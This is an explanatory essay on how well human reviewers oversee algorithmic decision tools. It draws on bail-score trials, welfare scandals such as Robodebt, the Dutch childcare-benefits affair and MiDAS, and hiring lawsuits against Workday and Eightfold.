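Employers may not be able to rely on recruiters to correct a biased ranking. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of their choices. These were short online tasks with invented candidates, and a recruiter who will have to work with the person hired may take more care.

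### Giving judges a score: Dane County and Utah

Some field studies compare judges who see the tool's score with judges who don't, which measures the effect of giving judges the tool. Others compare judges' decisions with what the tool alone would have done, to measure what human judgment adds.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known trial of the first kind, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout of it only if the case number was even. The printout also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, under which the defendant goes free on a promise to return. In every case the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's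 job, family and record.

The interim data cover the first arrests of 1,891 people:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Nobody knows how the people in the last row would have behaved with a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) showed how to compare the judge's errors anyway. Because the case numbers split defendants essentially at random, the share who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both columns. The share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble was 0.7 percentage points higher with the score, so the share given needless cash bail must have been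 0.7 points lower. The other error, giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble (the first row of outcomes), fell by 1.1 points. Total errors therefore fell by just under two points, but chance alone could easily move that figure by seven points in either direction. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed hearings.

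*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court officials responded to the score. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when officials saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all defendants went on to new criminal activity when officials saw the score, and 27% when they didn't. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

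Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons, neither certain. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County. Bail also seemed to do little, since they estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave well with cash bail but badly without it. If that estimate is right, even a perfect reviewer with a perfect score could have changed very little, so the trial isn't strong evidence that the officials reviewed the scores badly.

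When Utah judges disagreed with the same tool, they tended to be harsher than it was, whereas in Dane County most disagreements arose because the tool was harsher than the judge. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files without a hearing. When the tool recommended release without bail, judges who saw the advice still set cash bail in about 72% of cases, compared with about 80% for judges who didn't see it. The paper shows that whether the score improved decisions in Utah depends on how bad cash bail is compared with new crimes, which data can't settle.

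### Letting judges overrule a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the strongest evidence on overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges received a locally developed score with a recommendation to release or detain, and overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released.

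The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look like a poor predictor. For defendants the judge detained, they estimated outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released almost everyone with similar scores.

The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better.

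The successful judges had similar politics to the others and about as much experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used. They differed in how they used other information. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges cared more about mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail.

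These results assume that the judges were trying to consider only the risk of misconduct, as the law required. The researchers found similar results when they tried several definitions of misconduct and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. However, a judge with some other unrecorded aim could still look less skilled than they are.

The Dane County data seem to show the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For missed hearings, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if one needless cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as one wrongly granted signature bond. But that comparison used the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions, whereas Angelova and colleagues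 removed differences in harshness. The studies also examined different tools, and Dane County's ranked local defendants poorly. A judge may well improve on a weak tool with an overly strict threshold but worsen the results of a better tool.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from outside the courts. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires. Abaluck and others found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat.

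### Overrides that aren't mistakes

Some judges overrule a risk score because they care about something it doesn't measure. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first US state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines as a way to keep low-risk drug and property offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the advice. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

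Part of the explanation is probably that judges were consistently lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending, as the 2019 version of the paper reports. Many people consider the young less blameworthy and easier to reform, so a judge who shortens a 19-year-old's sentence may have understood the score correctly. An auditor who counted every such override as an error would be deciding that preventing reoffending matters more than mercy. The judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

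### Blame, elections and workload

Kentucky provides unusually clear evidence that liability affects what reviewers do. From March 2011, judges there could see whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Because the method of calculating risk stayed the same, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

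Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, which the law now required them to consider. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Decisions without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk, so the advice probably changed something other than their predictions.

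Albright thinks the recommendation changed who would take the blame. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that a judge's mistake is visible only when the judge is lenient and something goes wrong, because nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have come back to court. When the recommendation is to release, the judge can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. The same incentive could lead a caseworker to follow bad advice to investigate a family, because a caseworker who rejected the advice would be blamed for any later tragedy.

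Public scrutiny before an election can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so following the advice more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better.

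Workload encourages both kinds of failure. A benefits officer with three minutes per file can't do much except agree. A nurse who has learned that most sepsis alerts are false may quickly dismiss the next one, which is known as alert fatigue. Mistakes are even harder to catch if the software shows only a score, because reviewers can't tell whether it reflects something they already know. For example, a nurse who can't see that an alert came from a fever they have just treated may count the fever twice, once in their own judgement and again through the score.

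### Effects that change with practice

Reviewers may behave quite differently after a year with a tool than they did in their first week. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

They separate the effect of having used a tool for some time into two parts:

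$$\text{overall effect}=\text{immediate effect}+\text{habituation effect}$$

The immediate effect is the change in performance when someone first uses the tool, and the habituation effect is any further change as they keep using it. Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of patients correctly without a tool and 76% when they first use it, but only 68% after a year because they have stopped checking its answers. The immediate effect is +6 percentage points, the habituation effect is −8, and the overall effect is −2. A two-week trial would measure the initial gain but miss the later decline, so its results would favor buying the tool.

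A third measure, the skilling effect, compares people who have just lost a tool with people who never had one. If the doctors in the example diagnosed only 65% of patients correctly when the software failed, a year of using it would have lowered their unaided accuracy by five percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that could measure the loss of skill Recht expects. In it, some doctors would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at staggered times.

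Their argument also points to a weakness in the Dane County trial, where the same judge handled cases with and without the score. If the judge learned to assess risk differently from seeing scores, that change would carry over to the cases without them and hide part of the score's effect. Imai and colleagues looked for such carry-over and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses Dane County data to simulate several judges and shows how a trial's method of allocating cases can bias the measured effect on their decisions.

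### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make things worse. A legislature that would have rejected a tool may accept it because a person will check the results. When the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who signed off on the result.

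Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. The main safeguard would apply when the agency decides whether to buy the tool, rather than when a caseworker reviews its output.

The field evidence supports much of Green's first claim. In the bail study, nine out of ten trained judges with full authority to overrule the tool made its results worse. Many of their decisions would probably still count as meaningfully human under laws based on whether a reviewer has authority and considers other information. A decision can therefore meet a legal test of human involvement without protecting the defendant from the tool's mistakes.

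But one judge in ten did improve on the algorithm, and doctors' judgement improved the predictions for some of the X-ray patients that Alur and colleagues studied, so human review can sometimes work. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency that buys a tool usually doesn't know whether its reviewers can improve on the tool's predictions. Review may also be worth having where it doesn't improve accuracy, for example because it gives the affected person someone to argue with.

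### Conditions under which review helps

The best-supported condition for catching a tool's mistakes is that the reviewer has relevant information the tool lacks. The successful bail judges outperformed a model that predicted their own decisions from the facts available to the tool, which suggests that they used other information well. Angelova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which algorithmic predictions didn't help radiologists make more correct decisions on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. But extra information isn't enough, since the less successful judges had the same reports and used them badly. Before relying on review, a hospital can use the test Alur and colleagues developed to check whether its doctors add anything to the software. The same check matters if a tool passes doubtful cases to staff instead of deciding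 them.

Reviewers can't correct a decision unless they have the authority to change it. The bail judges had that authority and most still did harm, so it isn't much of a safeguard on its own. The Kentucky results suggest that authority also matters less when using it exposes someone to blame. An agency that wants its staff to overrule bad advice should protect them when a reasonable override turns out badly.

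There is little evidence on whether giving reviewers more time helps, and none of these court studies varied how long judges had. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and a few still did better than the algorithm. More time probably helps only if the reviewer uses it to learn something that isn't on the form.

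Feedback on outcomes should help too, but judges get it only about the people they release. Vivid feedback can also make decisions worse, as shown by how the less successful judges reacted to violent crimes by other defendants. A court could instead tell each judge every few months how often released defendants in different risk groups returned to court. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts outside the algorithm, but they didn't test such training.

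Some laboratory evidence supports having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants disliked the designs that worked best. The participants were choosing ingredients for meals, so the effect on a bail judge could be different.

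Override rates are easy to audit, but auditors can learn very little from the rate alone. The good and bad bail judges overrode the tool about equally often. A rate near zero might mean that staff approve everything, or that the tool is excellent. Auditors need to know whether the overrides were right, which takes a lot of data. The 62 bail judges had an average of about 610 cases and 110 overrides each, yet the researchers could only estimate how many judges were good, not reliably identify which ones. A court could therefore learn from an audit that its overrides do harm on average, but not which judges to retrain.

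An agency can test for automation bias more directly by giving reviewers some practice files with deliberate errors, much as Qazi and colleagues did with doctors. If a benefits office mixed 50 such files into a month's work and staff caught five, it would have good reason to stop calling their sign-off a safeguard. The office would have to remove the practice files before anyone acted on them. It should also check how often staff overruled correct recommendations, or it will reward them for rejecting everything.

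### Trials that measure what happens to people

Most of these conditions still need testing in working agencies. A trial could randomly assign caseworkers to three groups. The first would work without the tool, the second would see its score and review it as usual, and the third would write down a judgement, speak to the applicant and then see the score. For low-stakes, easily reversed decisions, such as small loans, a fourth group of cases could be decided by the tool alone. The trial should last long enough for caseworkers to form habits, and some of them should lose access to the tool partway through.

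The researchers would have to track what happened to the people affected by the caseworkers' decisions. In Dane County, officials' decisions moved towards the tool's advice while crime, missed hearings and time in jail stayed the same, so researchers who measured only agreement with the score would have reported a success. In a welfare trial, researchers could count wrongly stopped payments, missed rent and the weeks it took to correct a mistake. Because they would randomise caseworkers, they would need many of them as well as many cases, so most local offices would have to join with others to run the trial.

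## What happens to people when a tool is wrong, and can they get it corrected?

After a reviewer approves a tool's mistake, the person it affects is often the only one who still has a reason to look for it, and may already have lost a lot.

### What people lose

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with a formula for deciding how many hours of home care disabled people needed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. According to Overlap Podcast (2026), a judge blocked the formula in 2018 because the state hadn't told people that the rules had changed, not because the mathematics was wrong.

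Teachers in Houston lost their jobs because of scores from software made by the company SAS. The method was secret, so the school district couldn't check the scores itself. After a lawsuit, which it settled for $237,000, the district stopped using the scores to dismiss teachers.

New York State's parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016 despite his excellent record in prison. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that an assessor had answered one question on his COMPAS form wrongly. Rodríguez could identify the mistake, but he couldn't show how much it had raised his score because the maker of COMPAS kept the weights secret. The board granted him parole the next year.

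The largest known failures have been in benefit systems. These systems have taken income from people who were entitled to it, accused them of fraud and put families under severe strain. They have also made people disprove debts that a computer calculated. This matters a lot when records are old, because an agency that has to prove a debt must drop it if nobody can find the payslips, whereas missing payslips count against a claimant who has to disprove it.

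### One fault, thousands of people

Suppose a caseworker decides 20 cases a week and gets one in ten wrong. That is two people a week, or about 100 a year. Software with the same error rate that decides 20,000 cases a week wrongs 2,000 people a week, or 104,000 a year. In general,

$$\text{people harmed}=\text{cases per week}\times\text{share wrong}\times\text{weeks until someone stops it}$$

Software is easier to correct than a thousand caseworkers, but someone has to find the fault first. That can be hard because each person harmed sees only their own letter and may assume that the mistake is theirs.

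Even a short delay in correcting an error can be expensive. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports a settlement with consumers whose lenders received incorrect credit scores in 2022. The cause was a coding error that lasted three weeks, so the case is not evidence of how well learned models predict, but it gives an idea of what one undetected fault can cost a company that supplies thousands of decisions a day.

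### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Dutch parents can get a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority scored applications with a risk model that learned from past cases, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials received no explanation of why the model had selected a file.

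The authority's interpretation of the law turned a check that would have been a nuisance for most of these families into a disaster. A family that had received €9,000 but couldn't prove it had paid the last €300 of its own share of the fees might have to repay the full €9,000. The authority also labelled many parents fraudulent or grossly negligent, and then refused them ordinary payment plans.

Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so a parent could show that the mistake was trivial and still lose.

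Many parents came under suspicion because investigators had targeted their childminding agency, whatever scores the model gave them. Wang and colleagues therefore probably blame the model too much when they attribute the wrongful accusations of 30,000 parents to it. They write that some of these parents ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

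The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed the pattern when many clients of one agency came to her with the same problem. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story, and a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020. The cabinet resigned a month later. Victims get at least €30,000 each, though many have waited years for an assessment of their full losses. The Dutch data-protection authority separately fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality.

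The effect on family life is harder to establish. According to Statistics Netherlands, the authorities placed more than 2,000 children of affected parents outside the home. When it compared affected families with similar unaffected families, it didn't find that the affair had made child-protection measures more likely. The comparison can't rule out that debt was the deciding factor in some of these cases.

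### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began on a large scale in 2016, checked what benefit claimants had told the government about their earnings. Claimants reported income every fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The system assumed that

$$\text{fortnightly income}=\frac{\text{yearly income}}{26}$$

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other 13 fortnights. The formula spread the yearly total of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government demanded money back unless the student could supply payslips, sometimes from several years earlier.

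The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Tribunal members ruled from 2017 onwards that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but those decisions weren't public, and the government neither appealed them nor changed its method. Claimants who appealed could win, but the government kept sending letters to everybody else. It conceded only in November 2019, when a claimant, Deanna Amato, took a test case to the Federal Court.

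The Australian government refunded the money it had collected through Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received advice in 2014 that the plan might be unlawful. Claimants used the commission's evidence to reopen their case, and the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

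Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. From October 2013, its MiDAS software checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, sometimes by spreading a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks. It sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer opened. If a claimant didn't reply within about ten days, the system could issue a fraud finding without anyone reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, so someone accused over $1,000 owed $5,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

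Overlap Podcast repeats the best-known figure about MiDAS, that a state review found 93% of accusations wrong. That figure comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases. The fuller review in 2017 gave these results:

| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

This comes to about 44,000 wrong findings. The table doesn't show how much staff helped, because they may have caught some mistakes or may have worked on a different sort of case. But even when staff were involved, the error rate was higher than any court would tolerate.

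Lawyers at a University of Michigan clinic saw the same pattern in many cases, and a lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone that year and later refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million.

### What fixed rules can teach about learned ones

Fixed rules produced Robodebt's accusations and, judging by the known faults, those from MiDAS too, so neither failure is evidence that machine learning predicts badly. In the Dutch case, a learned model helped choose whom to check, but a fixed legal rule determined how much those people owed.

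These cases are good evidence about what happens after the software produces an answer. An unread notice, a reversed burden of proof or a penalty collected before an appeal would do just as much damage if the accusation came from a neural network. With a more accurate tool, fewer people would be wrongly accused, but those who were would find it just as hard to clear their names.

Most learned tools only recommend whom to investigate, so somebody can gather evidence before making an accusation. But their faults can be much harder to state than those of a fixed rule. Anyone can explain in two sentences why dividing a yearly income by 26 is wrong, and a court that rejects that rule has in effect decided every case that relied on it. A learned model might be wrong about part-time workers with two employers and a recent change of address, and someone who wins an appeal against it may have established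 nothing about the next person.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures when it built Smart Check, a welfare tool. It was meant to pick out the benefit applications that deserved investigation, so that staff would investigate fewer people who had done nothing wrong. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reported on it in June 2025, after the city gave them unusual access to the model and its results.

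The city did most of what critics ask for. It chose a readable model of the same general type as Caruana's pneumonia model, used 15 facts about each applicant, and left out nationality, sex and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. Consultants tested it for bias, and the city consulted academics and a council that represents people on benefits.

The first version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers removed most of the gap by giving some training cases more weight. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with real problems. The city dropped the project after spending roughly €500,000.

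Supporters of careful development can call this a success, since the city tested the tool, found that it didn't work and stopped before it harmed many people. The benefit recipients' council had objected to the whole idea because it treated people asking for help as suspects. Its members took the failed correction as confirmation that no adjustment would have made the project acceptable. A statistician might say the city gave up too early. In a pilot with 400 honest men and 400 honest women, a model that wrongly flags exactly 20% of each sex in the long run could easily show a gap of five percentage points by chance.

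The accuracy result seems more important than the bias result. A bigger pilot might have shown that the new gaps were noise, and better training data might have helped, since the model was trained only on people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. But a tool that leads to more investigations and finds problems no better than caseworkers has no benefit to offset its risks. After dropping it, Amsterdam still had the caseworkers' own errors. One city's failure with a few thousand training cases can't rule out that others could do better.

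### Getting from a refusal to a correction

Few people face a system as open as Amsterdam's. Someone refused a job or a loan has to learn that a tool played a part, get the reasons, find the error, prove it and persuade somebody to change the decision. If 80% of the wronged people who reach each step complete it, about a third (0.8⁵) get a correction. If half complete each step, about 3% do. An organisation can therefore have a reasonable appeals process and still correct very few mistakes.

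New laws give some people rights to notice, reasons and review, but a right to correct data helps only when the data are wrong. The government had the Robodebt student's yearly income correct to the dollar but made a wrong inference from it.

Even with these rights, a correction can come too late to help. A benefits agency can repay money with interest, but an employer that discovers its mistake after six months has usually filled the job.

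Applicants can sue as a last resort, but they rarely do. Experts cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) suggest two reasons: many applicants don't know when employers use AI, and suing over new technology is complicated.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important hiring case began in 2023 and hasn't reached trial. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him. He accuses Workday of discriminating by race, age and disability. Four others over 40 joined him, describing hundreds of applications and almost no interviews.

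One of the disputed features compares a CV with a job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday says that employers choose whether to turn on such features and that their own recruiters decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs answer that a tool can take part in a decision without making it alone.

Judge Rita Lin accepted that theory as plausible in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) then let people over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. Lin reasoned that if the software put older applicants at a disadvantage, they all competed on unequal terms, however much weight each employer gave to the result. To get this preliminary certification, the plaintiffs only had to make substantial allegations.

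The plaintiffs have won most of the legal arguments since. In March 2026 Lin ruled that federal age law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so a higher court could still end the age claim. In June Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. That law can make a company directly liable for its own discrimination when it acts as an employer's agent (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). She also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in employment.

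Getting evidence has been much harder. In May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could mention the tests in a public fact sheet without losing that protection. The three lawyers advise other companies to organise their testing the same way. This is sensible advice for a client, but it lets a vendor advertise its bias tests while withholding the results from people who say it discriminated against them.

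The plaintiffs could not get the applicant data because of a contract. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the clause, under which the customer "owns all right, title and interest" to its content. The plaintiffs had already subpoenaed other companies, some of which told them to ask Workday.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of millions of applicants, and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the available data don't record it, and wouldn't give an opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature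 as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

The comparison between employers is probably weak evidence for the court. Suppose employers normally interview 3% of such applicants and a biased tool reduces that to 2%. Someone who applied once to each of the 112 employers would expect about three interviews without the bias and two with it, a difference that chance could easily hide. Over a million applications, the same bias would mean 10,000 fewer interviews. Detecting it would require large-scale records, which the plaintiffs have struggled to get.

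Workday's point about who was scored is stronger. A court can't hold a vendor liable for a feature that an employer never used, and the fact that 15,000 people had bad luck in the job market doesn't prove discrimination. The plaintiffs' lawyers have also caused some of the delay. A week before a January deadline, they asked for six more months, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". She will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.

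### Is an applicant's score a consumer report?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying a different legal route that doesn't require proof of discrimination. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) accuses the recruiting company Eightfold of using hidden AI to gather often inaccurate information about applicants and score them from 0 to 5. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and PayPal, according to Fortune (2026).

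The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that assemble information about people and supply reports on them to lenders, landlords and employers. If Eightfold's scores are such reports, applicants would have a right to see the information Eightfold holds about them and dispute mistakes. Before rejecting someone because of a report, an employer would also have to notify them and wait a reasonable time, then send a second notice (Fisher Phillips, 2026). An applicant could therefore correct a false job history while the job was still open, which a discrimination suit cannot offer.

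In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use, which analyses information people have provided, and that it isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The law firm Epstein Becker Green says the case is still testing the plaintiffs' theory.

The source of the data should matter a great deal. Software that only compares an applicant's CV with the job advertisement is like a spreadsheet the employer rents. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also collects information from unverified third parties, which is much closer to what a credit bureau does.

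### Secrets and divided responsibility

Someone harmed by a public agency's tool faces similar obstacles, because the agency and the vendor can each blame the other and the vendor can call its method a trade secret. That secrecy kept Rodríguez from showing that an admitted mistake mattered, and in Houston it kept even the employer from checking the tool's results.

Vendors have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their work, but a company can still show the material to a court, as the EU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires, or to an expert who must keep it confidential. A person appealing against one decision also rarely needs the whole model. Rodríguez, for example, needed someone to change one answer and run the calculation again.

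Governments and employers could settle much of this before they buy a tool. Overlap Podcast suggests contracts that stop vendors from using trade secrecy against the person affected, make them share liability and require them to keep every version of a model so that auditors can rerun it. If a vendor updates its model every month and keeps no old versions, nobody can later find out why the model gave a particular score in March. The podcast also proposes treating any change to the weights as a change in the rules, which would have given Arkansas patients the notice they lacked. This would be unworkable for a model that its owner retrains every week, unless it applied only to changes above a certain size.

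### Reporting failures as airlines do

Aviation has a way to find patterns that individual victims can't see. American pilots and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A separate agency investigates crashes, and its conclusions about the cause can't be used in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for people to cooperate.

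A similar system might have shortened Robodebt. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the scheme, told the royal commission that she had warned senior officials about it in 2017. Confidential reporting to an outside body would have given staff like her another way to raise concerns. The royal commission was an effective independent investigation because it could demand documents and question ministers, but it began nearly three years after the government stopped relying on averaging.

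Incident reporting has worked less well in medicine. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm done to patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Staff often didn't realise that what had happened should be reported. Wrong decisions about people are likely to be even harder to recognise, because a wrongly refused loan, for example, looks the same as a correctly refused one. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk tools to report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights, but they can only report breaches that someone has noticed.

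Agencies could notice more errors by treating successful appeals as a warning. Suppose a system makes 1,000 accusations, 20 people appeal and 18 win. Neither the 1.8% of accusations corrected nor the 90% of appeals won gives the system's error rate, because nobody has reviewed the other 980 accusations and people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Checking 50 of those 980 at random would take little work and show whether most of them are wrong. If the error rate were like that of MiDAS, about 42 of the 50 would be wrong. A law could require this check, and a pause in collection until it is done, whenever more than a third of appeals succeed.

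This would work for benefits, where a wrong accusation leaves a file that an investigator can reopen. Rejected job applicants seldom appeal, so to find errors in hiring, an investigator would need the power to obtain records from both vendors and employers. The plaintiffs in the Workday case have been trying to get such records through the courts, but nearly four years after Mobley sued, they still don't have data on applicants' ages.
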